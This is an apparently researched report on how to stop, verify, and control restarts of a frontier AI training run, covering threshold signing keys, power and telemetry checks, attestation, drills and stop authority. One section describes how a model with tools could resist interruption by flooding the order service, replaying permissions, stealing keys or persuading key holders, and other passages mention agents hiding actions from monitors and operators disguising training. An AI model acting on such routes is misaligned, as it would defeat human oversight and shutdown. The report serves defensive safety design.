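A FROST signing attempt fails if one of the chosen signers goes silent or sends a faulty reply, and the coordinator then has to start again with someone else, which is a drawback in an emergency. The coordinator can limit the delay by asking all five holders for commitments and continuing with the first two to answer. Connolly and colleagues also mention ROAST, an additional protocol that keeps FROST working despite uncooperative signers. A compromised coordinator cannot forge a signature unless enough holders are also compromised,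 but it can block one, so every holder should be able to take over as coordinator.

A simpler method is to give each holder their own ordinary key and have the provider count valid signatures until it has two. The holders then need no coordinator or signing rounds, and a holder who doesn't respond doesn't delay the others. But each provider has to store five public keys and update the list whenever a holder changes. That is little work with three providers, so separate signatures are probably the better choice for stopping the invented job. FROST suits a system with thousands of verifiers, such as chips with little room for keys. The arithmetic of thresholds is the same for both methods.

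### Two to stop, four to restart

Suppose there are five key holders. Each can be reached in time with probability 0.9, each key is compromised during the run with probability 0.01, and all these events are independent. The probability that at least k of the five can be reached is

P(k) = Σ C(5, j) · 0.9ʲ · 0.1⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 5

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from five. With 0.01 and 0.99 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives the probability that an attacker holds enough keys to forge an order.

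| Signatures required | Enough holders reachable | Enough keys compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.99999 | 0.049 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.9995 | 0.001 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.00001 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 0.00000005 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.590 | 0.0000000001 |

Suppose also that one real emergency occurs during the run. Requiring three signatures for a stop instead of two would raise the chance of failing to stop by 0.0081 and lower the chance of a forged stop by 0.00097. The third signature is worthwhile only if a forged stop costs over eight times as much as a failed one, which seems unlikely if AI agents are loose on outside systems. Requiring just one signature is worthwhile only if a failed stop costs more than about 107 times as much as a forged one, or roughly $460 million if a forged stop costs $4.3 million. Failing to stop the run could cost more than that in some emergencies, so there is a case for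 letting one person stop at least part of it.

Restarting is less urgent than stopping because the run is already idle, so the holders can take their time. If each of the five holders can be reached within two days with probability 0.99, at least four will be available in that time with probability 0.999. But a forged restart could set a dangerous model running again.

These figures alone don't show that restarting should need four signatures instead of three, since three already hold the risk of forgery to one in 100,000. The stronger reason is overlap. If three holders could restart the run, two could stop it and the other three could immediately start it again. With a threshold of four, two holders who object leave only three, which is not enough. In general, any group that can stop a run can also keep it stopped if

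k(stop) + k(restart) > n

and here 2 + 4 = 6, which exceeds five. The price is that two stubborn holders can keep a harmless run idle, so a dispute needs a route of appeal, and the choice of holders matters a great deal.

A FROST key has a single threshold, so the developer would need one key for stops that any two of five holders can use, and another for restarts that requires four of the five. Providers must accept each key only for its own purpose. If a holder stores their shares of both keys on one device, a thief who takes the device gets both shares.

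The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose all five holders use the same model of signing device, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a flaw in it exposes every share. The risk of a forged restart is then at least 0.001, some 20,000 times the figure in the table. Holders in one time zone may also all be asleep at once. Using different devices, cities and working hours brings the real probabilities closer to the calculated ones.

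### The root key of the internet

The best-documented system of this kind protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. A chain of signatures lets software check that nobody has altered the answer to a lookup. The chain begins with one key for the root, the top level of the domain name system. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through an affiliate.

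ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) describes how the root zone's key-signing key is protected. The key stays in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the private key. Three of seven "crypto officers" from outside organisations must activate the key. In total, at least seven people in four roles must cooperate, including those who control the safes, run the key ceremony and witness it. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups requires five of seven other volunteers to bring their shares of it.

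ICANN chose these combinations to keep the probability that a dishonest group could assemble below one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The officers alone would not meet that target, since the probability that at least three of seven are dishonest is 0.004, so most of the protection comes from the other roles. ICANN's 5% is also more pessimistic than the 1% assumed for the invented job. At 5%, the probability that an attacker could forge a two-of-five stop is 0.023, and the probability for a four-of-five restart is 0.00003. Restarts would still be safe, but the developer might want to protect the stop keys better.

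The root key system is far too slow to copy for an emergency stop. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), from the ICANN department that looks after the root, allows 30 days' notice for a signing ceremony. If someone steals the key, ICANN aims to publish an interim one within 48 hours. ICANN can wait this long because officers sign in advance, so at least 33 days of signatures would remain even if the key were lost. A stop order has no such reserve of signatures, so the ceremony is a model for creating keys and approving restarts.

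Strangely, the policy gives every smartcard the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in a public document. IANA evidently relies on cards, safes and witnesses rather than the PIN.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Another precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these links for American weapons stationed in Europe, partly out of concern that a host country's troops might seize a weapon or a local commander might use one without authority.

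Such a lock authenticates an order to act. If the code is wrong, late or missing, the weapon remains inert, which is the safe result. If a stop order needed a code in the same way, the run would continue whenever the code didn't arrive, which is the dangerous result. The proper counterpart of a permissive action link is therefore the permission to run. Petrie's security blocks work this way. Each starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on, so even a restarted chip stays locked until a fresh licence arrives.

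Anyone can press a factory's emergency stop button without a code, and releasing the button does not by itself restart the machine. But the button is on a wall where colleagues can see who presses it, whereas people anywhere in the world may be able to reach a network service.

Staff under pressure can defeat an authentication system by writing the code on the wall, and they may do the same with a stop procedure that they consider too slow. The nuclear case offers a possible example. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the US Air Force had long kept the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros so that the lock would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it.

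### Storage, loss and replacement

Each holder of a stop key should keep it in a small signing device that never releases the private share and that works away from the office. Petrie recommends certified hardware security modules, strict physical access controls and encrypted backups in several places, because someone who destroyed every licensing key would permanently disable the chips. The same precautions protect the restart key. If one trusted person generates and deals out the shares, that person's computer briefly contains the whole key. Holders can avoid this by generating the shares jointly, using a procedure that Connolly and colleagues mention but do not specify.

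Losing a share affects the restart key much more than the stop key. If one of the five stop shares is lost, the probability of reaching at least two of the remaining four holders is still 0.996. If one restart share is lost, all four remaining holders have to take part, and the probability of reaching enough holders at short notice drops from 0.919 to 0.656. A second loss makes restarting impossible until the holders establish a new key.

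Providers should also respond differently depending on which key is stolen. If someone steals the restart key, providers should reject it at once, even before a replacement exists, since the worst result is a run that stays stopped. If someone steals the stop key, providers should keep accepting it until the new key works, despite the risk of a false stop, because rejecting it sooner would leave no way to sign a stop command. The replacement needs authentication that the stolen key can't provide, such as signatures from four holders using the restart key or a meeting in person.

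A provider that has missed a key change will reject genuine orders. The operators of the DNS root key had the same worry on a much larger scale. Wessels and Arends (2026) recount in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the operators delayed the first replacement, planned for October 2017, by a year because signals from some servers suggested that they did not have the new key. Few of those signals were reliable, but the operators preferred to wait. They also had to retire a key generated in 2023 before it was used, because the manufacturer had stopped supporting the hardware that held it.

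For the latest key change, ICANN published the new public key in January 2025 and first signed with it 21 months later. ICANN (2026) warned that lookups might fail for operators who had not updated. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that the change on 11 October 2026 went as planned, though ICANN was still assessing reports of affected systems. ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027. In the invented job, the developer can telephone staff at all three verifiers, so the old and new keys could overlap for a day. Each provider should accept a test order signed with the new key before anyone retires the old one.

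### Rehearsal and a second channel

A key used only in emergencies can be missing for months without anyone noticing. ICANN acknowledges that staff may discover the loss of the root key only at the ceremony where they need it. Regular use limits how long a loss can go unnoticed. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the ceremonies usually take place four times a year, and once a year each holder of a recovery share has to prove that they still have it.

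A stop key needs more frequent practice, because people have to use it within minutes. Each week, the developer could call all five holders without warning and have two of them sign an order whose scope is "drill". The providers would verify the order and reply, but let the run continue. A year of these calls gives 260 attempts to reach a holder, enough to estimate the probability of reaching one, assumed to be 0.9, to within about four percentage points. Drills at night and on public holidays are the most informative. Occasionally the order should stop a small real job, because a drill that only tests signatures won't reveal whether C's software verifies an order but fails to carry it out.

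The holders and providers also need a second channel that does not depend on the developer's network. They can use the telephone, but because AI systems can now imitate voices convincingly and callers can fake their numbers, the engineer at C should hang up and ring two holders back on numbers recorded before the run began. A holder can also dictate a signed order. A typical 64-byte signature is 128 hexadecimal characters, which takes a few minutes to read out. If the telephone network is down as well, someone can take the order to the data centre in person, printed as a machine-readable code.

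An unsigned telephone call should be enough to stop a site but never to restart one. An engineer who stops a site because of a false call loses some computing time. If a call could also restart the run, a convincing caller could bypass the four keys otherwise needed to restart it.

### Keeping the model away from the stop channel

The model in training must not be able to read, send or delay anything on the stop channel. A model with tools could otherwise carry out all four attacks: flooding the service that receives orders, replaying a recorded permission, finding a key in a file, and writing a persuasive message to a key holder. Reinforcement learning could favour these attacks even if the model has no wish to survive, because an interruption ends an attempt before it can earn a score. An agent scanning a network for something else could also disable the service that receives orders by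 accident.

If a signing key had been stored on one of Hugging Face's clusters, the agents that broke in during July 2026 could have reached it. Keys should therefore be kept on devices outside every network the run can use, and the service that receives orders should run in a separate account at each provider, with no network route from the accelerators or test environments. Key holders should not let an AI assistant operate the device they sign with, and the model should not help write or approve the software that checks orders. Instructing the model to leave the channel alone does not replace any of these measures.

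Keeping the format of a stop command secret would add little security, since a model trained on much of the internet may know what one looks like. The system's rules can be public as long as the private keys are safe, just as ICANN publishes its procedures for the root key.

### Whether there is time to check

Signed orders save time compared with telephone calls between strangers, which matters because agents can do damage in seconds. The 20 minutes allowed for authentication at C in the earlier time budget were for reaching an engineer at night. If software at each site verifies the signature and carries out the order, authentication takes less than a second everywhere, and the stop latency falls from about 65 minutes to about 45.

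Gathering the signatures takes longer than checking them. Two holders may each need five minutes to wake up, find their device and read the order. The responders can avoid most of this delay by calling the holders when the alarm sounds, so that they are ready when the 30-minute decision period ends. The delay remains a problem if the danger is clear within a minute, before two holders have answered.

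For that case, the developer and providers can agree beforehand that an engineer on duty may stop the local site without a signature, with a signed confirmation to follow. C's engineer could halt only C. If the alarm was false, idling C for half an hour wastes 5,000 accelerator-hours, worth $15,000, and loses the work since the last checkpoint. The same half-hour at A costs $45,000. These sums are small compared with the harm an agent could do in half an hour of free access to outside systems.

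The agreement has to state what happens if no confirmation arrives. The site should stay idle until the key holders send a signed answer, because if the run resumed automatically, an attacker could undo the stop by blocking the confirmation. Two holders can confirm the stop, after which restarting the run takes four. Releasing the site after a false alarm could reasonably require three signatures. On the earlier assumptions, three holders can be reached with probability 0.991, and an attacker could forge their release with probability 0.00001. The release would need its own key, which must have no effect once two holders have confirmed the stop.

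An attacker could still send repeated false reports until the staff stopped responding. Providers should therefore investigate every unsigned stop and record who ordered it. They could also limit unsigned stops to a few a day at each site, as long as the limit never applies to signed orders or to cutting the test environments' outside connections.

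## How to prove that the run has stopped

After a provider accepts a stop order as genuine, its senders still need to know whether it worked. In OpenAI's incident of September 2026, the automatic stop failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours. In the hypothetical job, if provider C replies "run 4417 stopped", the developer knows only that some program at C sent that message. C's 10,000 accelerators may still be training, and even if they have stopped, someone could restart the run later on other machines.

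### Three claims

To say that the run has stopped is to make three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The order arrived at every site.
- Computation ceased at every site.
- The run has not resumed, either at these sites or anywhere else.

A signed reply can show within a second that the shutdown order arrived. Measurements on known machines in known buildings can show within minutes that computation has stopped. It is much harder to rule out that the run has resumed, because it could restart on any suitable machine in the world at any later time.

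The developer, the providers and an outside inspector each see a different part of this.

| Party | What it can observe itself | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | its orchestrator, its cloud accounts, the replies from each site, whether a site still joins the exchanges | each provider's account of its own machines |
| Provider | the control plane, network switches and power supply at its own site | the developer's inventory of the run, and everything about the other sites |
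| Outside inspector | its own instruments, and whatever it sees on a visit | the provider's floor plans and machine lists, and the developer's list of checkpoints |

The developer and the providers both lose money while the run is stopped, so either might be tempted to report a full stop when part of the run is still going. That is one reason to involve an outside verifier, and the audit duty in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act and California's plan for independent verification both suggest a role for one.

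### Replies, records and readings

Signed acknowledgements are the quickest evidence. C should send one when it has written the order to disk and another when its control plane shows none of the run's machines active. The second should include the order's sequence number, the time and a count, such as 1,250 of 1,250 machines terminated. The developer can compare the count with its own inventory to check whether C has left out a data hall.

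The signature shows that C's key signed the reply, not that the reply is true. If the software that terminates the machines has a fault, or an intruder controls it, C can unknowingly sign a false report. Providers could start sending signed replies now with ordinary signature software, but A, B and C would have to agree on a format.

Scheduler records list which job ran on which machine and when it ended. Billing records list the hours for which a customer rented each machine. Every commercial cloud provider keeps both for its own purposes, which makes them a useful check on the developer. But billing records can't show whether a machine was computing, because a rented machine costs the same whether it is training or idle. A machine that has left the customer's bill may also still be running if the control plane failed to shut it down. Billing records are also slow to update. According to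 Amazon's documentation, its cost reports refresh at least once every 24 hours.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a more formal version, a registry in which the data centre's operator records the type, model, project and size of every AI workload. They think an operator could probably falsify a registry with so little detail, for instance by entering one large job as several small ones.

Accelerator telemetry consists of readings from the chips, such as their utilization, memory use, power draw and temperature. Most research on telemetry tries to tell training from other work, which is difficult. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a classifier using one reading per second identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when an operator disguised them.

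The task is easier after an emergency stop because the accelerators should be idle, with activity close to zero and memory almost empty. The memory reading matters because a run paused in memory also shows no activity, but each accelerator at C would still hold at least its 1.4-gigabyte share of the training state.

Today's accelerators provide telemetry, but the readings pass through software on the machine, and whoever controls that software can change them. The developer normally controls it on a rented machine, so an inspector who suspects the developer should prefer readings from the server's management controller, which the provider runs.

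### Network traffic

In the hypothetical job, each site sends about a terabyte to the others every 10 minutes. If C is still taking part, its next exchange will show up on the links within 10 minutes, so the developer can check this without C's help.

Traffic inside site C is better evidence that it has stopped than a missing exchange, because a site that trains alone also sends nothing to the others. C's machines have to swap results at every training step, and the provider's switches count the data passing through each port. If those counts fall to the low background level of idle machines, C can hardly be training a trillion-parameter model. A small group of agents could still be running unnoticed in the test environments, which need little bandwidth. The provider also controls the switches, so an inspector has to trust the provider or attach separate equipment.

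Network limits could also make a restart harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links out of it. The pods could still answer text requests, which need little outside bandwidth, but would be poorly suited to training a model together. Inspectors could check the wiring and install cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within one or two years. After a stop, C might rent out its freed machines under such limits instead of leaving them idle.

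The hypothetical job shows a weakness in limiting a pod's outside bandwidth. Its 14-terabyte training state, divided among 128 accelerators, comes to 109 gigabytes each. Some recent chips have that much memory, so one pod could hold a full copy of the model. At an assumed outside limit of 1 gigabit per second, the pod could send a terabyte to other pods every 2 hours and 13 minutes. Training would be slow and less efficient, but possible. Scher and Thiergart themselves warn that progress in distributed training may make the limits ineffective.

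### Attestation

Attestation is a signed report from hardware about what it is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how it works on Nvidia's accelerators. Nvidia fuses a secret identity key into each chip during production. The chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign reports. An outsider checks a chain of five certificates from the chip up to Nvidia, asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked, and then reads the report. The report identifies the chip's firmware and driver.

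The host computer can make a similar report about its own software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. This report can't show whether the machine is still training.

To use attestation as evidence of a stop, C would have to end the run, restart each machine with a small, known program that does nothing, and then collect the reports. The inspector should send every machine a fresh random number to include in its report, so that old reports can't be reused. Attestation suits a stop that leaves the power on, because a machine without power can't sign anything, and one that doesn't answer might be off or still training.

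C could also mislead the inspector by submitting reports from other genuine accelerators. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's system does not establish where a machine is. The developer can prevent this substitution by recording every accelerator's certificate before training begins. Physical attacks are harder to prevent, and designs often exclude them. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large models, assumes that the accelerator is trustworthy and doesn't cover swapping chips or inserting a device on the memory connection. Everyone also has to trust Nvidia's keys.

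Attestation has improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds had H100 accelerators with the necessary confidential mode in production, and the direct links between those chips were unprotected. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links, so a report can cover a group of accelerators. Attestation is ready for some rented machines in 2026, but a developer would have to choose the hardware and turn on the confidential mode before the run. That mode also hides the machine's memory from the provider, who can still switch the machine off but can't inspect what it is doing.

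### A drop of 15 megawatts

Computation uses electricity, and an inspector can measure electricity without trusting any software. Suppose each accelerator in the invented job draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so the assumption is reasonable for somewhat newer chips. C's part of the run then uses

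10,000 × 1.5 kW = 15 MW

and the site's demand should drop by that amount when C switches the machines off. The corresponding figures are 45 megawatts at A and 30 at B. If C ends only the programs and leaves the machines on, the drop is smaller. With idle machines drawing a fifth of full power, it would be 12 megawatts.

A drop in power use has to last to be good evidence that the run has stopped, because saving a checkpoint can also cause a brief dip. Scher and Thiergart quote Meta's report of instant power fluctuations "on the order of tens of megawatts" during the training of Llama 3.1.

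The meter should sit between the backup supply and the machines. If it measures only what the site takes from the grid, C could continue training on generators or batteries while the meter showed the drop expected from a shutdown. An inspector can also check the cooling, since nearly all the electricity turns into heat, whatever its source.

Even a well-placed meter with an error of 1%, or 150 kilowatts, could miss 100 accelerators at full power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power reading allows. For the invented job, 100 accelerators would be a small part of the training run but could still run many agents, so the test environments need a separate check.

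The largest problem is that a provider normally rents freed machines to the next customer, so C's power demand could return to 15 megawatts within minutes even though the run has stopped. An inspector who saw only the total could not tell this from a run that had briefly paused. Proving the shutdown by power use therefore requires C to leave the freed machines idle, which costs $720,000 a day at the rental price assumed earlier.

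An hour with the machines empty would be enough to measure a steady drop, inspect some machines and clear their memory, so C could then use them again even while the run is still barred. After that, training could resume at C only as a new job, and C would have to look for it among its customers' jobs, as any other provider would.

### Recognising training by its rhythm

If C has to rent the machines out immediately, the pattern of their power use may still help show whether the run has stopped. In each training step, power use is high during heavy computation and then falls during communication, a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues developed a method that tracks this cycle even when its speed drifts. In their simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training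 run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary meter that averages over minutes would show the 15-megawatt drop but not the cycle.

Only one of eight ways to disguise training, extreme variation in the amount of work per step, defeated the detection method. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

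The method would probably apply to C, whose accelerators work in step with one another even though the three sites exchange results only every 10 minutes. But it detects a rhythm and doesn't identify whose training produces it, so another customer's legitimate run would set it off. It would also miss agents that kept running with frozen weights. All the evidence comes from a mathematical model of a data centre that doesn't have enough energy storage to smooth the signal away.

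Measurements closer to the chip are faster. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor around a supply cable of one H200 accelerator and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Kimpson fitted a detector only to the readings from idling and inference, the declared work, so that it would raise an alarm when the current looked different. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

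Kimpson also tested what happens if the recording of normal work is wrong. When the recording left out idling, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so an inspector who had prepared only for inference would get constant alarms from a properly stopped site. A dishonest operator could cause a less obvious error by training secretly while the inspector made the recording. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of normal work completely hid one kind of disguised training and caused no extra alarms. The usual safeguard, checking that the detector reacts to known training, didn't expose the problem because the detector still flagged over 99% of undisguised training.

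At a stopped site, the inspector can watch someone restart the machines and then record them while they are idle, which leaves much less room for this trick. However, Kimpson tested only one accelerator and a small model, with 168 million parameters. Scher and Thiergart expect that it will take one to three years to develop sensors for individual chips and install them widely. As of 2026, measuring a site's total power demand is established practice, but recognising training from the site's power signal is still being researched.

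### Looking at the machines

One of the two measures Scher and Thiergart list under emergency chip shutdown is to unplug the whole data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Outsiders could check this by measuring the site's power draw, if they also know about any generators there, or possibly by using thermal cameras. Scher and Thiergart recommend housing AI chips separately so that a shutdown doesn't cut power to other users of the building.

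The other measure is to unplug particular chips or servers and leave the rest of the building on. Cameras or visiting inspectors could confirm that they are unplugged. AI chips need racks, cooling and network connections, so an operator can show that they are idle by, for example, taking them out of the racks and stacking them on a table. This is convincing, but removing 1,250 heavy servers could take days, and the provider would have to put them back afterwards. For the invented job, switching off the racks and sealing their power connections would be more practical.

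An inspector can check a random sample of machines instead of every one. Suppose 12 of C's 1,250 machines, containing 96 accelerators, are still running. An inspector who picks 300 machines at random has about a 4% chance of missing all 12. The inspector must choose the sample, and C's list of machines must be complete, because sampling from the list can't reveal a hall that C left off it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors also compare chip identifiers, read activity logs and look for signs of tampering. Comparing identifiers would show whether C had moved some of the run's accelerators elsewhere before the visit.

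Barnett and colleagues give both periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres their highest grade for technical readiness. But an inspector who needs six hours to reach C can't help responders decide whether to send a second stop order, while cameras and meters installed before the run can. A visit also covers only one moment. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), if other methods can't show that chips are free of prohibited work, countries would have to power them off, and inspectors or other approved means would continually verify that they stayed off.

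### Whether the run has resumed

Suppose providers A, B and C have all stopped, inspectors have seen the powered-down racks, and power demand has fallen by 90 megawatts. Someone with a copy of the checkpoint then rents machines from a fourth provider, D, and continues training. The evidence from the first three sites is still accurate, but it doesn't prove that the run has stopped.

The run might be continuing in a secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden computing capacity is the first part of AI verification to fail as sites get smaller. Satellites can usually spot a data centre above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, by its large cooling plant. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 accelerators fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre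 above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Ownership records also have gaps. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

But someone could resume the hypothetical job without a secret building, by renting 5,000 accelerators from an ordinary, well-known cloud provider. The run would continue at about a twelfth of its original speed, and its 7.5 megawatts of power use would look like any other customer's.

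Customer checks are the obvious defence. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that sellers of computing verify the identity of their buyers, as banks have done for decades, and that auditors review logs of how customers use it. If A, B and C told other providers which run had stopped and who had worked on it, D could examine a sudden large order from the same people. The checks are weaker against a front company or a stolen account. A buyer could also order 500 accelerators from each of ten providers and join them with low-communication training, and each order would look modest. Identity checks only work against the run if providers share information about large orders.

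In compute accounting, the operator of a data centre shows what its chips were doing for so much of the time that the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden run. Suppose D has 50,000 accelerators, which amounts to 1.2 million accelerator-hours a day. If D can account for 99% of those hours, the other 12,000 equal what the full invented job used to do in 12 minutes. Over 30 days, the gap would grow to six hours of the full job's work, so even a small daily remainder matters.

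Customers' declarations about their jobs also have to be true. Scher and Thiergart describe checking them by re-running small parts of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the resulting weights with those the customer recorded. They rate this method as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to five years to develop. Customers would have to hand over their code and data for the check, which is a lot to ask of companies that had no part in the stopped run.

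A checkpoint inventory lists each copy of the weights with its location, the people who have access to it and its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If D computes the hash of the weights that a new job loads, it can recognise an exact copy from the stopped run. But this check is easy to evade, because a tiny change to a single weight gives a completely different hash.

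A stronger rule would require the owner of each large job to show where the job's weights came from. Training a new model starts from random numbers, and Scher and Thiergart suggest generating these from a declared seed, a number from which a checker can reproduce them exactly. They consider this highly feasible within a year. To continue training an existing model, the owner would have to name a permitted starting checkpoint whose hash matched. A resumed run could not pass either test, even if its owner had altered every weight slightly. The owner could still submit false records of a fresh start, and exposing them would again require re-running part of the job.

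None of these methods covers an unlisted checkpoint copy running on uncounted machines. People may be the best remaining source of evidence, since restarting a trillion-parameter model takes skilled staff. Scher and Thiergart recommend protecting whistleblowers who report such work, as do Koopmanschap and Barten.

An inspector cannot check an assurance that a run has stopped permanently, so any statement that the run has not resumed should specify the time, checkpoints and providers it covers. The developer could state, for example, that as of noon on Friday nobody had opened any of the listed checkpoints, and that four named providers had accounted for 99% of their accelerator-hours. An inspector can check that statement and ask for a new one the following week.

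### Testing the stop beforehand

A stop can fail because of a fault that nobody notices until the emergency, such as an expired key, a changed firewall rule or a new rack missing from the inventory. Tests limit how long these faults stay hidden. If faults arise at random at a rate of λ per year and each test finds and fixes them all, a fault lies hidden for half the interval between tests on average. The average chance that the stop fails when someone needs it is then approximately

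p = λ · T / 2

where T is the interval in years. With three independent sites, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)³. The table assumes 0.1 hidden faults a year at each site.

| Time between tests | One site's stop fails | At least one of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 14% |
| 6 months | 2.5% | 7% |
| 1 month | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 week | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Yearly tests leave roughly a one-in-seven chance that part of the run survives the first stop order. The fault rate is an assumption, but at any low rate, testing twelve times as often cuts p by a factor of twelve.

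The quality of the tests can matter more than their number. Suppose monthly drills check signatures and replies without terminating any machines, so they find only 80% of faults, and a full test once a year finds the rest. The chance of failure at one site is then 1.3%, three times what it would be with complete monthly tests, and most of it comes from the faults that the drills can't detect. The sites may also share faults. If A, B and C all run the same stop software, one bad update could disable it at all three.

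Testing a shutdown of the whole job is affordable. Stopping it for 10 minutes just after an exchange idles 60,000 accelerators and costs about $30,000, plus the time to reload the checkpoint. Twelve tests a year cost as much as two hours of normal running. Testing C alone costs about $5,000, but only a joint test shows whether the orchestrator tries to move the work elsewhere when all three sites close.

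A good drill tests all three claims. The developer sends a real order and compares the replies with its inventory. The inspector measures how far power demand falls at each site, which gives a better figure for the next emergency than the assumed 1.5 kilowatts. Then a team with old credentials and a copy of a harmless test checkpoint tries to restart the job, first at C under another name and then at a fourth provider. If the team succeeds, the developer has found a gap with little harm done.

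ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an undated proposal from a campaign group, calls for a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It follows the example of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. The proposed drill covers models in service, so a training run at three providers would need its own. On the assumptions above, testing every six months would also leave a 7% chance of failure at one or more sites.

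It is unclear whether any developer has rehearsed a stop across several commercial clouds. Companies may hold such drills privately, and publishing the results would reveal weaknesses to attackers and customers. They could still publish the date, the number of providers and how long the last site took to stop, without describing the faults they found.

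## Who in the companies may stop the run and restart it

Even a well-rehearsed stop needs someone with the authority to order it. Frazier (2026) notes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want AI kill switches but have left it unclear who would use them and when. In the invented job, five private parties could hold that authority. The times in the table are estimates.

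| Candidate | What it knows | Time to act | Incentives | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | the alert and the state of the machines | minutes | fear of blame for a costly mistake | sabotage by someone angry or bribed |
| Safety team | the model's behaviour and earlier warnings | minutes if on call, otherwise hours | finding danger is its job, but the developer pays it | a stop used to win an internal argument |
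| Chief executive or board | finances, plans and legal position | hours for the executive, perhaps days for the board | revenue, competition, reputation | ignoring a real alarm or restarting too early |
| Each provider | power, traffic and bills at its own site | minutes | fees, liability, sometimes a competing model | halting a competitor's run |
| Outside evaluator | whatever the developer lets it see | minutes if on shift | a name for independence, but also continued access | leaking secrets or favouring another laboratory |

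The engineer on duty can stop a run quickly enough. The long delay at OpenAI in September 2026 came from doubt about whether the run should end. The engineer therefore needs written permission to stop a run on suspicion, and a promise that an honest mistake will not count against them.

Specialist teams know more about the model, and at Anthropic one has taken precedence over research. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort in early April that superseded other work where necessary, and that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But expert review can also go wrong. Human reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

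A chief executive can weigh a stop against the company's plans but has strong reasons to keep training. A board can correct this only if it is independent and can meet in time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the company's filing for a stock market listing, reports that a trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. But the founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust.

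An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the laboratory with access to its systems. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to host such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same, but no known public commitment lets them stop a run. Outsiders can find faults that employees miss. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. An evaluator on shift could act as quickly as an engineer, but covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people allowing for holidays.

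### A short halt on anyone's word

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that any worried member of the technical staff should be able to halt training immediately. The proposal is for a hypothetical US government project to build human-level AI, but a company could use the same mechanism. The employee would tell a designated contact, who would carry out the halt without asking anyone else. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and stay away from the model during their turn, in case it has learned to manipulate people.

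Longer halts need approval from more senior people. The employee might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk monitoring teams within an hour. If the threat seems credible, the board and a senior government official hear of it within several more hours. The board then decides whether to extend the halt. Before training resumes, the technical teams have to present a safety case to the board.

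Hastings-Woodhouse cites Toyota, where anyone on a production line can pull a cord to stop it, and airlines, which train junior crew members to speak up. Stop-work programmes in construction are a weaker precedent because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, the related right in American law lets a worker refuse a dangerous task but not halt a whole project.

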